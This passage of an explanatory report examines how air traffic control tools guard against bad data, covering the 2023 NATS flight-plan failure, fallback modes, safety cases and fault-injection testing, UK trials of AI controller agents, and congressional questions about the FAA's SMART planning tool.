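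The 5% is only an illustration. For the flight plan that stopped the UK program, the shared portion was effectively 100%, because the backup ran the same software. NATS's two servers also depended on each other in a less obvious way, because only one of them held a database that the program needed at start-up. The database did not cause the failure, but engineers had to start that server first to restore the service.

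Using different software in the backup would help, although two teams could still misread the same unclear requirement. The panel that investigated the failure asked NATS to explain which of its systems have backups that use different software. The Civil Aviation Authority accepted the resulting review as complete in December 2025.

The FAA defines independence in more detail for navigation equipment. An airline whose main system relies on GPS normally needs a second system that does not. Separate radio receivers are not enough if both rely on the same navigation computer, because the rule covers all the equipment the aircraft needs to navigate.

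The FAA relaxes this rule for flights that go more than 50 nautical miles offshore. It lets two GPS systems count as independent there because it considers interference unlikely. That assumption would be doubtful near some conflict zones, because an aircraft at 37,000 feet is in line of sight of ground transmitters more than 200 nautical miles away.

Engineers can check whether safeguards are independent by listing what each one needs, including its sensors, clock, network, software and staff. A planning aid and conflict alert may share nearly all of these, whereas conflict alert and airborne collision avoidance share little apart from the aircraft's transponder and the altitude it reports.

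### Should a tool stop or continue in a reduced mode?

When software detects a fault it cannot correct, it can stop or continue with fewer functions. Stopping prevents wrong advice but immediately shifts the software's work to people. For example, if a planning aid stops while checking 15 aircraft for conflicts, the controller has to watch all 105 pairs of aircraft.

If three aircraft have doubtful positions, the tool can mark those three and continue to check the other 12, which form 66 pairs. The controller then has to watch the remaining 39 pairs, a little over a third of the total. If eight aircraft are doubtful, the tool can check only 21 pairs and the controller has to watch 84. It may then be better for the tool to stop than to leave the controller with a screen on which most aircraft carry warnings.

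A reduced mode works best when the software can identify which data are doubtful and most of the rest are good. If the software cannot determine how far a fault extends, it should stop. The screen must also make the change obvious, as the ISR and TRK labels do on the FAA's displays. Controllers could get used to a warning that stays on the screen for weeks, so a reduced mode also needs a time limit and, in busy airspace, a traffic limit.

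Controllers working without a tool often have to handle fewer aircraft. If they lose surveillance and have to keep aircraft on the same route ten minutes apart, the gap at 480 knots is 80 miles, or 16 times the usual 5-mile minimum. They also have to keep aircraft already in the sector separated while they change to the new method.

Traffic limits take time to work because many flights take off hours before they reach the affected airspace. NATS therefore announced its first UK-wide limits a little over two hours into the August 2023 failure, well before its stored flight plans ran out. NATS later concluded that storing more than four hours of plans would help little or not at all. After four hours, most of the information controllers needed was about new flights or recent changes, which staff would have had to type in anyway.

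Manual entry was also slow because the incoming plans came out of a single printer in a different format from usual, and staff had to translate them by hand. According to their checklist, traffic managers should expect an outage of up to one hour. NATS found no plan that covered the whole process from failure to recovery.

NATS eased the limits by exempting 365 flights that staff judged they could handle. But at 20:30, more than two hours after the last restriction ended, Gatwick still expected only four arrivals an hour instead of about 20. NATS attributes the low traffic that evening mainly to decisions that airlines and airports made without knowing how long the failure would last.

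Staff also need to practise working without tools that rarely fail. NATS found that not all engineers who might have to respond to an incident received the same incident training as controllers, and it began to create joint exercises. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK aviation industry held its first joint rehearsal in February 2025 and plans to hold one every year.

The table matches the main types of fault with the safeguards most likely to stop them.

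| Fault | Most useful safeguard | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field or impossible value | Format and range checks | Software fills in or replaces the value instead of rejecting it |
| Valid message that crashes the program | Quarantine | Too many messages fail for staff to handle |
| Old data | Time stamp from the moment of measurement | The clock is wrong |
| One faulty navigation satellite | RAIM with at least six satellites | Too few satellites are in view |
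| Spoofed satellite signals | Comparison with radar | The radar takes its time from the same signals |
| Aircraft missing from one sensor's data | Comparison with another sensor or the flight plan | The aircraft is missing from both |
| Wrong altitude from the transponder | A reading from a separate instrument on board | Both instruments use the same sensor |
| Misheard altitude clearance | Selected altitude from the aircraft | The aircraft does not transmit it |
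| Unsafe recommendation | Independent monitor | The monitor uses the same bad data as the tool |
| Conflict that the ground systems miss | Airborne collision avoidance | The other aircraft's transponder is off or reports the wrong altitude |
| Software defect that stops the main system and backup | Different backup software, or manual work with less traffic | Both versions have the same defect, or staff lack practice |

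## What must be shown before such a tool goes into service?

Listing safeguards does not show that they work, so developers of safety-critical systems often write a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by test results and other records, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommends this method, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026).

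The argument starts from one broad claim, such as "The tool is safe with bad data", which is too vague to test. Developers divide it into smaller claims that a test can prove wrong, such as "When the weather data are more than ten minutes old, the tool marks every route that depends on them." They also write down their assumptions, for example that the time stamps are correct, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

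### What belongs in a safety case for bad data?

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis of each input. They ask what the tool would do if the data were absent, late, wrong, duplicated or in conflict with another source, whether anyone would notice, and how much harm could follow. For a tool with 200 inputs, five kinds of fault make 1,000 cases, which are tedious but possible to check. Two inputs can also fail together. There are 19,900 pairs, and five kinds of fault for each input make almost 500,000 combinations.

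Nobody will examine all of those, so engineers can start with inputs that share a supplier, clock or network. These are the most likely to fail together, as radar feeds and radio links did in the US outage of November 2026.

The next step is fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt the inputs to a copy of the tool and record what it does. They can replay a day of recorded traffic, so they know what really happened. They should corrupt the data where it enters the system, because changing a value after the software has cleaned the data and filled the gaps bypasses the step most likely to hide a fault.

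A safety case also states operating limits, the conditions in which staff may use the tool. Keane and colleagues set such limits for Pepper and colleagues' simulator of London airspace. The simulator covers civil aircraft between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and its data leave out military, police and emergency flights. Keane and colleagues propose that the software check live data against the limits and alert the AI agents using it when its predictions are no longer reliable. An agent might then hand control back to a person. But an aircraft can cross a limit in flight, for example by declaring an emergency, and the person would then take over just as the work became harder.

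Trials with controllers should include data faults that cause wrong advice and missing warnings, and the same faults should affect the controllers' own screens. Otherwise, the trial measures how well people catch errors when they have good data to check against. Before anyone acts on its advice, the tool can also run in shadow mode, receiving live data while staff work as usual.

Rehearsing the fallback means taking the tool away without notice, at the traffic level the tool makes possible, and measuring how long controllers can cope without it and how long traffic managers need to reduce the flow. If controllers can cope for only 20 minutes and reducing the flow takes 40, the fallback does not work, even if staff know the procedure well.

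Once the tool is in service, staff should record each recommendation with the age and quality of its inputs, whether anyone followed it and what happened. Engineers can then compare its errors on good and bad data. They also need to decide beforehand which results would make them withdraw it, and to stick to that decision. The FAA administrator said that before the November outage, a technician forced through a router installation after a first attempt had failed (*FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

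### A sample test

Suppose a flow tool recommends routes around storms, and its developer claims the tool detects when its weather data have stopped changing. The numbers in this test are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Material | 300 recorded storms, each from a different day |
| Fault | The weather picture freezes at a random moment, but messages keep arriving with new time stamps |
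| First pass criterion | In all 300 runs, the tool marks or withholds every route that depends on the weather within 12 minutes |
| Second pass criterion | In 300 matching runs without the fault, the tool gives no more than three false warnings |

If the tool passes all 300 fault runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults. If it misses one, they need 473 runs in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim. The second criterion is needed because a tool that always gave a warning would pass the first. If the tool gives three false warnings in 300 runs, testers can claim with the same confidence that its true false-warning rate is below about 2.6%.

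The storms have to come from different days, because 300 variations of one storm would mostly repeat the same test. The result applies only to frozen weather data. A picture that updated on time but showed every storm 20 miles too far east would not trigger a warning.

When the software cannot detect a fault, the test has to measure the fault's consequences. Suppose a sector can safely take 40 aircraft, and a fault hides a fifth of those present from the tool. If 30 are present, the tool counts 24 and may send 16 more, bringing the true number to 46. A suitable pass criterion is that the true number never exceeds 40 when up to a fifth of the aircraft are missing from the data.

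The developer could meet this criterion by having the tool plan for no more than 32 aircraft. In the example, it would then add only eight, for a true total of 38. If 40 were already there, it would count 32 and add none. But on days with good data, a fifth of the sector's capacity would go unused. Comparing the count with filed flight plans would probably waste less capacity, provided the count and the plans do not depend on the same failed source.

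### Which of these steps do current rules require?

EASA gives the most detailed guidance on data for learned models. Its concept paper on machine learning, which Keane and colleagues use, covers whether data are complete, representative, recent enough and uncorrupted, and how developers handle outliers and sensor errors. EASA also expects a system to monitor whether it is still working within its stated limits. Its expectations depend on how much the AI does. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them as a team, and Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision.

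The concept paper is guidance, so a developer does not break the law by departing from it. Keane and colleagues describe the guidance on AI from EASA, the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority as draft. EASA put proposed rules on trustworthy AI out for consultation in late 2025, but they are not binding until adopted. Air traffic organisations must already manage the safety of changes to their systems, whether or not those changes involve AI.

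In the United States, the FAA's air traffic organisation has its own safety management system. Staff must identify the hazards of a change, judge how likely and how severe they are, and record the result in a document that managers sign. This requirement is more definite than the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, which describes work the agency intends to do. But the FAA both operates and regulates the service, so the office that oversees the work belongs to the same agency. In the UK, a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates NATS.

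A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, adds requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, a category that includes AI used in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". In a letter, House Democrats summarise the requirements as testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The memorandum binds agencies rather than software companies, and an agency can waive a requirement if it explains why in writing.

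The EU's AI Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply but not in air traffic. A grid operator's tool could therefore fall directly under these requirements when they take effect, while a similar tool for air traffic controllers would not face such requirements until aviation rules include them.

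These rules and guidelines cover what developers should examine, but they do not set a general pass mark, such as the 1% in the sample test, for bad data. The developer has to propose one and persuade the regulator or agency to accept it.

### Did the UK's tests of AI agents include bad data?

Carvell and colleagues built their test from the five-month course that NATS gives new trainee controllers. The course includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, and the researchers made versions of them available to AI agents. They held back the final exercises as an unseen test. Each agent directed traffic in three 30-minute exercises while NATS instructors watched, graded it and wrote reports. A certified assessor used the reports to decide whether the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination were satisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

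Neither agent passed. In January 2025, Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths, was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk, which follows a decision tree, was not satisfactory in anything. The developers revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, and in August 2025 it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

No aircraft lost separation under either agent, but the assessors objected that some instructions would not have kept aircraft apart if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed. In one set of exercises, they found six such failures by Hawk and an unsafe clearance. An automatic score based only on losses of separation would have rated both agents perfectly safe.

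The instructors agreed fairly well. At least seven marked each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This agreement is clearly better than chance, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor gave it.

Carvell and colleagues report no tests with degraded data, and they left out the parts of the course that teach trainees to catch such data. The agents did not have to confirm the identity of an arriving aircraft, check the altitude its transponder reported, handle an aircraft without a working transponder or verify a pilot's read-back. The simulator added a transponder to any aircraft that lacked one in the original exercise.

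The researchers removed tasks that made agents harder to build but were not central to keeping aircraft apart. This is sensible for early research, but an agent could pass all four parts of the test and still accept every altitude it received. A harder test could include an aircraft whose reported altitude is wrong by 1,000 feet. The agent would pass if it questioned that altitude before clearing another aircraft through the first aircraft's actual altitude. It should lose marks for questioning every aircraft, since that would block the radio channel.

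The simulator must also be validated, because a test in an unrealistic simulator proves little. Carvell and colleagues replayed instructions from 46 trainee exercises and compared the simulated flights with the college's records. Average horizontal errors were between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles. In the worst exercise, about 8% of aircraft were off by more than 2.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, so staff checked by hand that these errors did not create or remove a conflict.

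Keane and colleagues are building a wider assurance case for the same simulator, but do not yet claim to have completed it. The case concerns accuracy and realism rather than safety. It follows the data from the original records to the simulated airspace, then to the predicted flight paths, and finally to the agents that use them.

Some of the researchers' examples show how cleaning can damage good data. If two aircraft mistakenly have the same callsign, software may combine them into one aircraft that appears to jump between them at an impossible speed. A simple filter would delete the positions, although all of them were correct. The records can also show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". The researchers correct this by checking the radar data for when the aircraft actually began to descend.

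That correction works only for past flights, because a live tool has to predict the descent before the later radar data exist. For live operation, Keane and colleagues propose warning when data arrive too late and comparing live data with historical records for the same period. The paper gives no results from deliberately breaking a live feed.

The simulator's model of aircraft performance was trained on data from July to September 2019, so tests on other months would be needed to show whether it works as well in winter. Keane and colleagues want evidence for each aircraft type and manoeuvre as well as overall, which would keep good results for common aircraft from hiding poor results for rare ones.

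### What is the case for SMART?

The FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), its planning tool for traffic managers, around Washington on 21 September 2026 and expanded it to all 22 US en route centres on 10 November. Air Space Intelligence is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, which also covers a replacement for the FAA's main traffic flow system.

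The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) argues that staff now have to gather weather, airport capacity and other data from separate systems, often using several screens and spreadsheets. SMART combines about 200 data streams so that staff can spot congestion earlier. Air Space Intelligence already supplies similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to an NPR report carried by KUNR. That experience is some evidence for SMART, but an airline plans only its own flights, and the FAA has to plan for everyone's.

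Combining the data could help staff notice contradictions, but it could also remove a check. The FAA explains in its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* that airlines and the agency often plan from different data, and that SMART is meant to give them a single shared picture. Using different data causes delays and wastes fuel, but it also gives an airline dispatcher a chance to notice that the FAA's weather or airport capacity data look wrong. With one shared picture, the airline and the FAA may both have the same error.

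Some evidence suggests that the tool is useful. According to FAA figures in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, it had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The FAA's best example, in Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes.

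These figures are weak evidence about rare errors. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the true rate could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. The published figures also do not separate routes that relied on complete data from any that did not.

The FAA's main safety argument is that SMART does not separate aircraft. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. If SMART stopped, controllers would still have their radar, radios and conflict alert. Traffic managers could go back to the older flow system for as long as the FAA keeps it running.

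The separation gives less protection against a silent fault. Bedford said the FAA is validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. A poor route could therefore reach the controllers' systems as an ordinary flight plan, even though SMART does not send data to those systems directly. The plan would still go through the usual checks and controllers would keep the aircraft apart, so the likely harm is delay or an overcrowded sector.

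Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. That would depend on SMART having newer or better weather data than the FAA did. A good test would replay that day with the original late data and check whether SMART recommended routes through the storm.

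### What evidence have lawmakers asked for?

On 9 October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter, published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office, they asked how well SMART performed "under severe weather, degraded data, or system outage conditions". They also asked whether managers had signed a safety risk document before the launch, whether the FAA had skipped any review steps, and whether the department considered SMART high-impact AI.

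The last question matters because a high-impact tool would need the testing, independent review and training set out in M-25-21. The FAA could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, and Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, has insisted that the tool is not AI for air traffic control. But the FAA announced the purchase in June as "Air Traffic Control Software". A written decision from the department would show whether it considers the tool high-impact.

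The lawmakers had heard that some safety staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also asked whether controllers could reject a SMART recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone recorded such rejections. Without those records, the FAA could not tell how often controllers had to correct the tool.

Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia called for independently verified testing and controller feedback, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. He signed the letter even though a conversation with Bedford had reportedly eased some of his worries.

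The FAA at first planned to demonstrate the tool only in high-level airspace and expand the demonstration as it validated the process, according to Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* gave the lower limit as 24,000 feet. The altitude limit is clear, but the FAA's fact sheet does not say how old or incomplete the data can be before staff should stop using the tool.

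The national expansion came 50 days into a 90-day evaluation. Another group of 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November to ask which data justified the expansion and what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. They asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would reply to them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI*, but no written reply appears to be public.

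At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the Washington area. Rep. Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford did not name any, but mentioned the tool's separation from controllers' systems and a safety officer working with the project.

Wider use will produce more data, which will make rare faults easier to find. But a trial is more convincing if its organisers decide what counts as success before they see the results. The FAA could still publish its criteria before the 90 days end on 20 December.

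House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, to audit SMART. Their request of 13 October covered risk assessments, testing, performance standards and training, according to MeriTalk. GAO does not appear to have announced an audit. GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026), published a month before the request, examines the cost and schedule of the FAA's wider modernisation.

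GAO's *AVIATION CYBERSECURITY* (2026) has more bearing on bad data. GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and how to reduce them. The FAA also lacked a defined way to detect all such threats as they happened. These findings cover US airspace in general, not SMART. But the new flow system that SMART belongs to uses real-time aircraft positions, so an analysis of that system's inputs would need the assessments the FAA had not finished.

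None of this shows that SMART is faulty. The lawmakers have publicly complained about testing, training, notice and speed, but they have not pointed to a particular recommendation that put aircraft at risk. The FAA may have a signed risk assessment and good test results that it has not published. Nobody outside the agency can tell from the public evidence whether the tool would handle bad data well.

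In the November letter, lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the speed of the rollout. If it did, other staff might stop reporting small errors. Even if the tool does well in tests, monitoring it in service depends on those reports.

### Can SMART "hallucinate"?

In their request to GAO, the lawmakers worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually means that a language model or other generative system invents something plausible, such as a nonexistent court case. From what its developer and the FAA have said, SMART mainly predicts traffic and searches for efficient routes. Buckendorf says "the AI does the math", and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

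Such a tool is more likely to fail in other ways. It might fill a gap with an old value, give a confident forecast from incomplete data, or find the best route for weather that has already changed. The result could be as wrong as a hallucination, but engineers would look for the cause in the inputs and test for it by injecting faults. Asking whether SMART hallucinates could lead to false reassurance, because the FAA could truthfully say no even if the weather data were an hour old.

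The word could still fit part of the system. MeriTalk lists air traffic control communications among SMART's inputs. If software turns controllers' speech into text, it could insert words that nobody said, as speech-recognition models sometimes do. A false report of a closed runway could then enter the forecast as if it were real data. The FAA has not said publicly whether SMART works this way. Answering the lawmakers' October question about which AI models SMART uses would be a good first step.
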